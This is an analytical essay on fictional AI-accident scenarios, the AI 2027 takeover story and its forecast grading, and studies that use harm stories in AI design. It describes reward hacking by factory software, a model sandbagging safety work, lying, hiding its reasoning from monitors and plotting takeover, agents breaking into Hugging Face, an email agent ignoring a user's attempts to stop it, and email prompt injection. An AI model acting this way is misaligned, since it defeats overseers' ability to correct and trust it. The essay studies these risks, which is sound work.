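Arnold and Toner sort the accidents into three kinds of failure, a scheme they took from safety researchers at the AI company DeepMind.

A robustness failure occurs when a system receives unusual input and malfunctions. In one story, millions of Americans use a phone app that looks for early signs of skin cancer. Its developer trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe, so it misses many cancers on dark skin, and hundreds of Black patients die. Their photographs have no defects but differ from the ones the app was trained on, a problem engineers call distributional shift.

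In a specification failure, the system pursues the goal its designers gave it, but that goal differs slightly from what they wanted. In one invented accident, an electricity company's software makes large profits during a heatwave by constantly changing how much power each plant produces. Its calculations leave out wear on the machinery, and in the fifth week dozens of turbines fail and cause blackouts.

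An assurance failure means that people can't adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. In one invented accident, tanker captains have begun to do without a human lookout because their computer vision system is so good. One foggy night, the system fails to warn of half-sunken debris, for reasons the company still doesn't understand. The debris tears open the tanker's hull, and toxic chemicals spill into the sea.

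The categories overlap. The missing lookout mattered only because the tanker's vision system had already failed. An assurance failure does no harm by itself, but it removes a safeguard, as when emergency cooling fails in an event tree. A policymaker who treated the tanker accident purely as an assurance failure might require lookouts without asking why the vision system missed the debris.

### "Ambulance chaos"

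"Ambulance chaos", the story with the witness, comes closest to a full incident report. During a bad flu season, New York City's hospitals adopt Routr, a machine-learning platform that redirects emergency calls away from hospitals likely to fill up and towards those likely to have room. It was trained on a huge archive of occupancy records and uses live data from ambulance crews, health agencies and hospitals.

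Through November and December, Routr works so well that the hospitals have beds to spare. At midnight on 1 January it starts sending calls from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens. By morning those hospitals are overwhelmed, and patients are dying in ambulances stuck in traffic outside. Months later, a state investigation finds that the dispatchers monitoring Routr saw the strange pattern develop and did nothing. One explains that Routr's earlier odd decisions had always turned out well, so "we just figured the AI knew what it was doing".

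In an endnote, Arnold and Toner name two sources for the story. One is Paul Scharre's 2016 report on autonomous weapons for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighter jets whose computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had missed. He also describes Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Its airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft was still flying normally, but the pilots misread its behaviour and made errors that stalled it.

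The other source is an article by the transport researcher Jane Macfarlane about the traffic problems navigation apps can cause even when they work as designed. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* summarises the article.

| Part of the story | Known pattern | What Arnold and Toner made up |
|---|---|---|
| Routr fails as the year changes | The F-22s' computers failed at the date line | The fault, which nobody explains |
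| Ambulances pile up in a few places | Navigation apps send many drivers down the same small streets | The Queens hospitals and the deaths |
| Dispatchers watch and do nothing | People often stop checking a system that has been reliable | The dispatchers and Routr's two good months |
| An inquiry finds out why | None given | The inquiry and the witness |

Elsewhere in the report, Arnold and Toner cite good evidence for the kind of overtrust the dispatchers show: a review of research on automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems) and an experiment in which people trusted a robot too much during an emergency evacuation. The Air France crash doesn't support it, because the pilots took control and made mistakes.

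The witness has no source, yet the quotation probably does more than anything else to make the story convincing. Real investigators would have to check it by asking whether the dispatchers had the authority to override Routr and whether managers had reprimanded anyone for doing so. A dispatcher might find it easier to admit to trusting the AI than to not knowing how to switch it off. In the triage premortem, the nurses stopped overriding the system because of the paperwork, not because they trusted it.

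The dispatcher's reasoning is also more sensible than it sounds. Suppose Routr had made 20 odd decisions and all had turned out well. If every failure rate was equally likely at the outset, the chance that the next one would turn out badly is 1 in 22, or about 5%. But this estimate applies only to decisions like the earlier ones. Sending patients from the whole city to a few hospitals was probably much stranger, and a phone call to Queens would have shown something was wrong.

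In his CNAS report, Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. At a rate of 100 patients an hour, Routr would misdirect about 17 if a dispatcher stepped in after ten minutes, and 600 if no one stepped in until six in the morning.

Nobody in the story finds out why the new year set off the fault. This is realistic, but it also meant that Arnold and Toner didn't have to explain the cause, which is the hardest part of an incident report.

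### Reward hacking at a chip factory

Some specification failures involve reward hacking, in which an AI system literally satisfies its objective or test in a way that defeats its purpose. Arnold and Toner's example is Optimizr, software that runs a computer chip factory. Managers give it goals instead of precise commands, and it runs thousands of simulations a minute to look for the best way to achieve them.

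Soon after the company switches it on, Optimizr sends unusual instructions to the factory's six lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips and cost over $100 million each. The machines overheat and melt, and the company goes bankrupt. Optimizr's goal was to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line that quarter. Without lithography machines there would be no chips to package, so the packaging line would never start and couldn't have an outage.

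Suppose that a normal quarter produces a million chips and three unplanned outages. If a higher score is better, the company's objective was in effect:

score = −outages

A normal quarter scores −3 and a ruined factory scores 0, so the ruined factory wins. The company could have included production:

score = chips − 10,000 × outages

A normal quarter now scores 970,000 and a ruined factory still scores 0. But Optimizr might then package faulty chips to raise the count, and the company would have to add another term.

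The logic is sound, but the plot is weaker. The machines melt because of a mechanical flaw that nobody knew about. Optimizr's simulations use the factory's schematics and sensor data, so it could hardly have planned to exploit the flaw unless those data implied it. It also didn't need to destroy anything, because leaving the packaging line off would have earned the same score.

The real cases that Arnold and Toner mention did much less damage. A boat in a video game learned to set itself on fire to earn points, and a robot learned to trick the person monitoring it into thinking it had succeeded. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also appear to have been trying to find out how the scorer in their test worked.

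### The real events behind the stories

Ten of the twelve stories have an endnote that names what inspired them.

| Invented accident | Kind of failure | Inspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer app fails on dark skin | Robustness | An article warning that this could happen |
| Driverless taxis brake for a face on bus adverts | Robustness | A face-recognition error in China; a car that braked for something it took for a person |
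| Missile defence system fires at a glare in the sky | Robustness | A Soviet false alarm in 1983; an American warship's shooting down of an Iranian airliner |
| Simulated data causes a blackout | Robustness | Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018; Google's automated data centres |
| Chemical plant releases chlorine | Robustness | None given |
| Insurgents trick the US Air Force into bombing school buses | Robustness | Experiments that fooled image recognition |
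| Power software wears out turbines | Specification | None given |
| Navigation apps send drivers into a wildfire | Specification | Wildfires in California in 2017 |
| Factory software melts its machines | Specification | A program that played video games; a cyberattack on a German steel mill |
| Tanker hits debris | Assurance | A page of Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* |
| Ambulances converge on Queens | Assurance | The F-22s and Flight 447; navigation apps |
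| Autopilot resists its pilots | Assurance | The Boeing 737 MAX crashes |

In the bus story, a company updates its driverless taxis so that they brake when they detect a human face near the windscreen. City buses carry adverts for a Bruce Springsteen tour. The taxis stop short whenever they come near one of these buses, which quickly causes thousands of collisions across the country.

The real error was much smaller. According to the BBC's *Chinese AI caught out by face in bus ad* (2018), police in the Chinese city of Ningbo used automatic cameras to catch jaywalkers and showed their faces on a large public display. The display briefly showed Dong Mingzhu, the head of China's biggest maker of air conditioners, because the system had mistaken her face in a bus advert for a jaywalker's. Police deleted the picture and promised to update the system, and her company thanked them for their hard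 work.

Arnold and Toner kept the printed face and changed nearly everything else. The police in Ningbo could correct the mistake afterwards, but a taxi brakes before anyone can intervene. The invented company also installs the same flawed system in every taxi at once, which Arnold and Toner list among the conditions that make AI accidents worse.

The wildfire story stays closer to its source, an incident during the Skirball Fire, which closed part of a Los Angeles freeway in December 2017. Navigation apps tend to favour roads with little traffic, but according to a report in the AI Incident Database, they did not consider that a road might be empty because of the fire. LAist, a local news site, reported that the apps sent some drivers into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders. The police warned people not to use the apps.

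In the invented version, an overturned truck blocks the freeway, the apps send drivers through an evacuated area, and the wind spreads the fire, which traps them. Arnold and Toner left out a safeguard that worked in 2017, when a police officer at an intersection turned drivers back from a suggested route that led towards the fire, according to another report in the AI Incident Database.

Arnold and Toner write that most of their stories are based on incidents that have already happened, but the endnotes support this only loosely. The skin-cancer story comes from a warning and the school-bus story from experiments. Many of the other precedents are real incidents that did not involve modern AI. Arnold and Toner point out that the 737 MAX did not use machine learning, and hackers damaged the German steel mill on purpose. These precedents show that the harm is possible, but not that a machine-learning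 system would cause it.

### The bus story and later events

Arnold and Toner expected many accidents like these in the coming years, though they did not claim that these exact ones would happen. They gave no probability or date and did not define "like these", so almost any AI accident could count as confirming their prediction.

A stricter test of the bus story would require an event after July 2021 in which a driverless taxi braked because it mistook a printed picture for something real, and another vehicle hit it as a result. There could be far fewer collisions than in the story. No reported event appears to meet this standard, but several meet part of it.

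The nearest case involved a privately owned Li Auto L9 on a Chinese highway in 2024. Its driver assistance system mistook a picture of a truck on a roadside billboard for a real truck and braked, and the car behind ran into it. Li Auto accepted that its system had made the error, Yicai reported, but the traffic police held the L9's owner fully responsible. CarExpert reported no injuries.

Robotaxis can also mistake printed images for real objects. In informal tests that CarExpert described, Waymo robotaxis stopped three times out of four for a man who stood on footpaths in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* describes a car that made an emergency stop for actors pictured on a bus. Nobody was hurt. The advert was for a film released in 2015, so the stop may have happened before Arnold and Toner wrote their story.

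Other cases involved similar braking but no picture. In October 2021, three months after the CSET report, Tesla released a driver assistance update that could make cars brake for no reason, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), a filing with the American road safety regulator. Gizmodo reported that Tesla withdrew the update from more than 11,700 cars and knew of no crashes. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that sudden braking by Zoox's automated cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which injured people.

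NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) gives figures for Cruise, another robotaxi company, that help to judge the scale of the invented accident. The agency analysed 7,632 episodes of hard braking and found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes, or about one for every 760 episodes. Some of that braking was justified, so the rate is only a rough guide. At that rate, 2,000 collisions would take about 1.5 million episodes. A fleet of 10,000 taxis that each braked for the poster 20 times a day would reach that number in about eight days. But Cruise had 1,194 vehicles, and a company would probably withdraw a faulty update within a week.

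Robotaxis have also failed by not stopping. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin hit trees, poles, buses and trucks in a single month, and that a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023.

American regulators collect reports of crashes involving driverless cars, so a wave of collisions like the one in the story would be hard to miss. It would be harder to tell whether the chip-factory story had come true, because a company could blame the melted machines on faulty equipment and never mention its software.

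### What the twelve accidents leave out

None of the twelve accidents involves a language model or an AI agent that acts on the internet. Optimizr, the closest to an agent, controls only the machines in its own factory. Arnold and Toner mention language models only in passing. They give predicting the next word of a sentence as an example of an instruction that designers might set, and an endnote quotes a writer's praise for fiction written by GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before.

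Anyone who used the stories as a checklist in 2021 would have asked about sensors, training data and complacent staff. They would probably not have asked whether a stranger could give the system instructions by email, which researchers later found was possible with EchoLeak. The three categories have lasted better than the plots. EchoLeak fits under robustness because hidden instructions in an email, like the patterns that insurgents paint on vehicle roofs in the school-bus story, are input that an attacker has designed to mislead the system. But a reader in 2021 would have had to make that connection without help from the stories.

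Grounding the stories in real events probably contributed to this gap. In July 2021 hardly any language-model agents worked on the internet, so there were few or no accidents to cite. But autopilots, missile-warning systems and ships' lookouts had long histories of failure, and Arnold and Toner could imagine AI doing the same jobs. Real cases make a danger easier to believe, but they direct attention to dangers that people have already met. The same trade-off applies to software that shows designers real incidents while they work.

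The two stories without endnotes, about a gas leak at a chemical plant and a blackout in a heatwave, are no more original than the rest, so leaving out the precedents would not have been enough to make the others more original. A writer looking for new kinds of accident could start with something AI has only just become able to do, such as sending emails, and work through the HAZOP guide words. The writer could then check the story against real cases instead of taking the idea from them.

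In part of one sentence, Arnold and Toner mention that an AI system might learn during training to resist human control, a danger with little precedent in 2021. But in the story that follows, which draws on the 737 MAX crashes, the autopilot resists the pilots because engineers designed it to smooth out sudden movements of the controls.

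## AI 2027 and other stories of AI takeover

Arnold and Toner barely mentioned that AI might learn to resist human control, but other writers have written whole stories about this danger. In these stories, AI systems gain so much power that people can no longer correct them or switch them off, an outcome called AI takeover. The best-known story, *AI 2027*, grew out of a writing exercise from 2021.

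### The vignettes workshops

AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI, ran two workshops where people wrote vignettes, which are short, concrete stories of how AI might develop. According to *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), the group wanted to know whether people could turn abstract views about AI, such as the claim that it will cause human extinction, into a plausible series of events. It also hoped to find recurring themes and to collect enough different stories that no single one would dominate people's thinking.

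The method was to write a draft, have others criticise its realism, and revise it, repeating this until the criticism died down. A critic might ask why the American government did nothing at some point, and the writer then had to supply a reason or change the plot.

This finds gaps that a lone author would miss. But it also invites the conjunction fallacy, since each reason the writer adds can make the story more convincing while making it less likely.

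In *forecasts vs. fiction* (Sun, 2025), an interview about scenario writing, Daniel Kokotajlo recalled taking part in the exercise. Many participants wrote ordinary fiction, such as a day in someone's life in 2035. He wrote a dated timeline, then spent about two months of half-time work turning it into an essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in August 2021.

The essay went year by year and got a good deal right. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted that models would work through problems in written steps, that developers would use more computing power on each answer, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that single training runs would cost $100 million. He expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been. One successful essay is weak evidence for the method, because people remember the vignette that came true and forget the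 others. Kokotajlo told Sun that dozens of people could probably have done as well if they had taken the time to write down their expectations.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo later joined OpenAI, where he wrote detailed internal reports on how a race to build human-level AI might unfold, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He left in 2024, worried that the company was acting recklessly, and founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the successor to his essay. About five people had worked on it full-time for more than half a year.

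The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw it away and started over. When the plot reached 2027 and became hard to extrapolate, they role-played the situation in about 25 exercises and borrowed ideas from them. More than 100 people commented on drafts. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it more entertaining.

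Many of the numbers came from separate forecasts. One of these used measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a coding task an AI can complete. This length, called the "time horizon", is the time a skilled person would need for the task. The horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The team asked when the trend would produce a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of an AI company's best programmer faster and more cheaply.

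Another forecast estimated how much AI would speed up AI research. A multiplier of 10 means that a company improves its algorithms ten times as fast as it would without AI. The team assumed that algorithms account for about half of AI progress and extra computing power for the other half, which AI doesn't speed up. Overall progress then accelerates by roughly:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

The scenario's political events were based on much less evidence. In an early draft, California passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that in reality never became law. For the 2028 presidential election, the team asked people in Washington and made a best guess.

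*AI 2027* depicts human-level AI arriving in the year the team thought most likely, but their medians, the dates they thought it as likely to arrive before as after, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, put his median for a superhuman coder at 2030.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the field.

- **Late 2025** OpenBrain trains Agent-1, which is particularly good at helping with AI research.
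- **Mid-2026** China starts to merge its AI companies' research into one national effort.
- **January 2027** Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that it could probably hack into other servers, copy itself and survive there, though not whether it would try.
- **February** Chinese agents steal Agent-2.
- **March** Agent-3 codes better than any person. It reasons in "neuralese", long lists of numbers passed from one step to the next, and people can no longer read its thoughts as English.
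- **April** The safety team catches Agent-3 lying less and less often. It can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.
- **July** OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public.
- **September** Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it, makes a year's algorithmic progress every week, and relies on Agent-3 to watch over a system that Agent-3 no longer understands.

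By this point Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developer did not intend. The root cause is that OpenBrain trained its models mainly by rewarding them for succeeding at difficult tasks. It also rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 therefore learned to succeed and to look good, and it treats the company's rules as a ruthless chief executive treats regulations. Contributing causes include the switch to neuralese, the weaker overseer and the race with China. The missed warning is the falling number of lies in April.

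In the autumn, Agent-4's overseers discover that it does some safety research better when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been trying to do the work badly. Tools that read its internal activity show it often thinking about deception and takeover. This is strong evidence against Agent-4 but not proof, and China is only a couple of months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

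In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the government comes to depend on this successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and OpenBrain builds models whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, but only a few hold power. The team wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

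### Grading the pace

Many of the story's claims have dates and numbers attached, and the AI Futures Project has graded them several times.

| Date | The project's verdict |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace during 2025 |
| July 2026 | More like 75% |
| August 2026 | Between 70% and 90% |
| November 2026 | AI-driven acceleration of research five months ahead of the scenario |

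AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each prediction a multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how this works. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and the story had the leading company reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI's valuation was at that level in October, after six months, which gives a multiplier of about 2/6, or 0.33. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

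The project then averaged the multipliers, and the result depends heavily on the method. A simple mean of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The project preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power counted only once, and got between 58% and 66%.

It used the answer to move the story's dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to far surpassing people at every mental task during 2027, which is about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take 32 to 49 months:

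21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 and 32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49

The transition would then run from about December 2027 to May 2029. The project expected the growth of computing power to slow, so it moved the range even later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

People who grade their own forecasts have to make choices that affect the score. The AI 2027 team had published a graph of the coding time horizon that contained an error. Measured against that graph, real progress ran at 0.66 times the predicted pace. Measured against a corrected curve from the team's 2025 model, it ran at 1.04 times the predicted pace. The corrected curve better reflects what the model implied, but readers saw the faulty one in April 2025.

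The set of predictions also changed between gradings. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) dropped the oldest ones, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. One of the dropped predictions, that the share of problems AI could solve on the software repair test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%, had been far too high. By the project's count, the best score was 74.5%. Dropping old predictions is reasonable if the aim is to measure current speed, but it means the August figure can't be compared directly with February's.

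The project does not seem to have deliberately graded itself generously. It chose the less favorable average and published its spreadsheet. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, reported higher AI scores on the same software test, 80% in August 2025 and 82% in September. The two counts probably differ over whether to include scores that models achieved with extra attempts. There would be less to dispute if someone other than the forecasters had set the scoring rules in April 2025.

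The project also admits clear misses. In February it noted that the leading American companies were no more than about two months apart, but the story gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months. In August it found no sign that China had merged its AI companies, although the predicted six-month gap between Chinese and American models seemed about right.

### Ahead of schedule in November 2026

In November, four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that AI 2027 reaches only five months later. In August, even their most aggressive forecast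 had given this less than a 4% chance. They now all expect that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

One advantage of this estimate over the earlier grades is that outsiders produced the key number. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. One of Anthropic's founders agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

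It is also a single measure. In the earlier gradings, the effect of AI on research speed was among the quantities furthest behind the story. Much of that shortfall came from the team lowering its estimate of how useful AI had been to begin with. Within three months the measure went from well behind to five months ahead, so either it is hard to measure, or it has changed very fast, or both.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the story's forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he put the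 chance of reaching the 2027 milestone somewhat below 50%, but thought it was clearly a mistake to give it no meaningful chance.

### Why the pace doesn't confirm the accident

Even if the story's dates had all been exactly right, revenue, benchmark scores and computing power would have looked much the same whether Agent-4 was going to betray the company or obey it. A reader who gave this kind of misalignment a 30% chance in 2025 should therefore still give it about 30%. Faster progress might justify a somewhat higher figure, because it leaves safety researchers less time. But the central claim, that training for success produces an AI that schemes against its developer, needs its own evidence.

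People can check some of the intermediate steps in *AI 2027*, so a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* was too pessimistic in complaining that nobody can grade claims about alignment until something goes badly wrong. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected neuralese to become worthwhile by April 2027. They wrote that if the AIs that automate research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In 2027, people can check whether the leading models still reason in readable text, although it is harder to tell whether the text is faithful.

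In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain can stop partly because it is well ahead of its American rivals. The lead between real American companies is narrow. A company only a few weeks ahead would gain little time by stopping alone, so its directors would face a different decision from the one in the story.

Some takeover stories now draw on real misbehaviour. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued that the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The differences, he said, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. A real incident can support the early steps of a takeover story, but those two differences separate a break-in from a takeover.

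### What the writers say they gain

Kokotajlo argues for writing scenarios mainly because the writer learns from them. While working on "What 2026 Looks Like", he had to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings when millions of people asked. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull official answers, and that customers would then demand more personality. He says he would not have thought about this without working through the years in order.

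His favourite example comes from the exercises for *AI 2027*. A player suggested using very advanced AI to build a reliable lie detector. China and the United States could then verify a treaty by questioning each other's leaders every day. The American president also used the device to test the loyalty of his own officials, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The example shows that one invention could make a treaty easier to verify and a government less stable, though it doesn't show that such a machine is possible. A policy analyst can study those effects without believing the rest of the plot.

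The other argument is that a specific story gives critics definite claims to reject. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but that a specific one is worth working out even when it is improbable. One sceptical response, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, calls the scenario "way off" and predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way.

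Few people have written a rival scenario. The *AI 2027* team offered prizes for alternatives and received about 15 entries, most of them poor. AI Impacts had wanted a collection of stories so that no single one would dominate, but *AI 2027* became famous more or less alone. The AI Futures Project has since added another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, but more stories by the same people can't fully make up for the lack of other views.

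### The timeline model and its critics

In 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model behind the story's dates. Sun sums up the charge as a dangerous illusion of certainty, created by a model with errors in it. One of titotal's main targets was an assumption about the time horizon. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24, and even infinitely many doublings take only:

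4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether AI starts with tasks that take a person an hour or a second. An AI that could barely do anything would therefore reach superhuman coding at nearly the same time as a capable one. The forecast depends much more on the assumed 10%, for which there was little evidence, than on measurements of what AI can do.

The team accepted part of this. In July 2025 it revised the model, which pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half, and in December it replaced the faulty graph. The forecasters conceded in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon a fully automated coder would need and people strongly disagree about how fast the trend will accelerate. They now give most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.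 The old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland had set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify.

Kokotajlo responded to the concern about an illusion of certainty by saying that the story is one branch of a tree and that events are extremely unlikely to happen exactly as written. That is a fair defence of the forecasters, who stated their uncertainty in footnotes and supplements, but readers may remember the plot and the year and never open a supplement. The criticism from titotal concerns only the dates. A model with better mathematics might predict that Agent-4 will arrive several years later, but that would not make Agent-4 any more trustworthy.

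### Too much competence

Ihor Kendiukhov objects to the people in such stories. Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, argues that many accounts of disasters with superintelligent AI (ASI) assume fairly capable developers and governments, and that safety researchers have neglected the possibility of an extremely incompetent response. He starts with real blunders:

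- At OpenAI, a programming mistake reversed the sign of a model's reward. The people rating its text had given sexually explicit passages very low marks, so the model learned to produce the most explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished.
- A director of alignment at Meta connected an AI agent to her email. It began deleting messages, ignored her attempts to stop it, and she had to run to her computer to halt it.
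- Another agent at Meta posted an answer without approval. An employee followed its bad advice, and for a time staff could see sensitive data they had no right to see.

*AI 2027* partly fits his description. OpenBrain lets spies steal its model and dismisses its safety team's doubts. But it also tests Agent-3 with staged temptations, compares the answers of separate copies, monitors its internal activity, and trains deliberately misaligned models to practise on. Agent-4 has to be extremely capable to get past these safeguards. In a low-competence version, nobody would have switched the monitors on, and a much less capable system could do the damage.

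The usual stories can help an author show that the danger is real, because if control fails even when a company takes many precautions, it will also fail when the company takes none. They are much less useful to an author who wants to find out what to fix. *AI 2027* points towards research on reading an AI's thoughts, which may take years, whereas an engineer could probably address the reversed reward in a week by adding an automatic check that stops training when the model's output changes suddenly.

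In each of Kendiukhov's examples, people noticed the problem and stopped it, and the harm was small. The examples show that AI companies make elementary mistakes, but not that such a mistake would grow into a catastrophe. To claim that it would, a writer has to explain why nobody would stop it in time.

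## Experiments with stories of harm in AI design

The people who built or set up the systems in Kendiukhov's examples could have prevented those mistakes if they had thought of them in time. Product teams often don't look for such failures. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who wrote instructions for language models. Six had no expertise in responsible AI, the field that tries to make AI products fair and safe, and none of those six usually considered possible harms as they worked.

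*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes many templates and checklists for anticipating harm from AI. But one engineer told Wang and colleagues about using such tools only when required to. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried giving designers invented stories of harm instead.

### A storytelling experiment

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, tested whether very short stories broaden the range of harms people foresee. In one example, software called MoodCapture scans a student's face before an online therapy session and gives her a depression-risk score of 0.2. She has learned to hide her distress behind a smile. The therapist trusts the low score, skips the questions about suicide and offers advice on managing time, so nobody notices that the student is suicidal.

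The researchers recruited 45 people, mostly students or professionals in computing and data analysis, and randomly assigned 15 to each of three conditions:

- The control group read no story.
- The story-only group read one story in which an AI health product helped someone and one in which it did harm.
- The discussion group explored a similar pair of stories for about 15 minutes with a panel of simulated experts, such as a doctor and an AI engineer, played by a language model. Participants could ask questions and give opinions.

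Everyone then filled in part of a model card, a document that describes what an AI model is for and where it may fail. They had to list at least two good and two bad uses of a product. For each use, they described who would use the product, what information it would receive, what it would do and what would result. They also suggested a remedy for each bad use. Two coders sorted the harms into 17 types, such as privacy violations, stereotyping and economic loss.

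### Measuring breadth with Shannon entropy

Counting the types that a group mentions gives a rough measure of breadth, but a type that one person mentions once counts as much as one that everybody mentions. Zhao and colleagues therefore used Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the answers spread across the types. If p is the share of answers in each type, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

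Suppose three groups each name eight possible harms of the hospital triage system.

| Group | Privacy | Delayed care | Stereotyping | Lost jobs | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For group B the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the sum is:

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. That number is 4 for group C's answers (2² = 4) and about 3.4 for group B's.

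The same calculation makes the results of the experiment easier to read:

| | Control | Story only | Story and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms counted | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types mentioned | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three commonest types | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Entropy | 2.329 | 2.927 | 3.701 |
| Equivalent number of equally common types | 5.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 |

The stories changed which harms people named but did little to increase the number, which was between four and five per person in every group. The control group mostly wrote about damage to health or well-being, loss of a service, and privacy. Only the discussion group mentioned economic loss, cultural harms or violence that technology makes easier. The benefits people named followed the same pattern, with entropies of 2.407, 3.242 and 3.868.

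### What the wider range is worth

Zhao and colleagues report that all these differences were statistically significant, but their test statistics run into the hundreds, which is implausible for groups of 15. They probably treated thousands of computer-generated resamples of the answers as new data. The gap between the control and discussion groups is so large that it would probably still be significant in a sounder test. The smaller effect of the stories alone is less certain.

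The coding adds more doubt. The two coders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for harms, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Seven of the 17 types appeared only in the discussion group and accounted for 15 answers in total, some of which a different coder might have put under more familiar headings.

The design also can't separate the effect of the story from that of the conversation, because no group had a discussion without a story. The software offered hints and "what if" questions meant to bring up bias, misuse and other risks, so some participants may have written down harms it had just suggested. Both story groups also saw five extra slides about using stories to think about harm.

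Most importantly, the researchers measured the breadth of the harms but did not check whether they were likely, serious or even relevant. They quote one storytelling participant on biased recruitment software and another on sexually explicit deepfakes, though the products in the study monitored people's moods, cared for people with dementia and estimated the carbohydrates in meals. If the coders counted those answers, the entropy rose without anyone identifying a fault in the product. Zhao and colleagues reply that breadth is the right aim at an early stage, when a narrow focus could hide unfamiliar problems. That is reasonable if somebody sorts the harms later, as a team does after a premortem.

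### AHA! and Farsight

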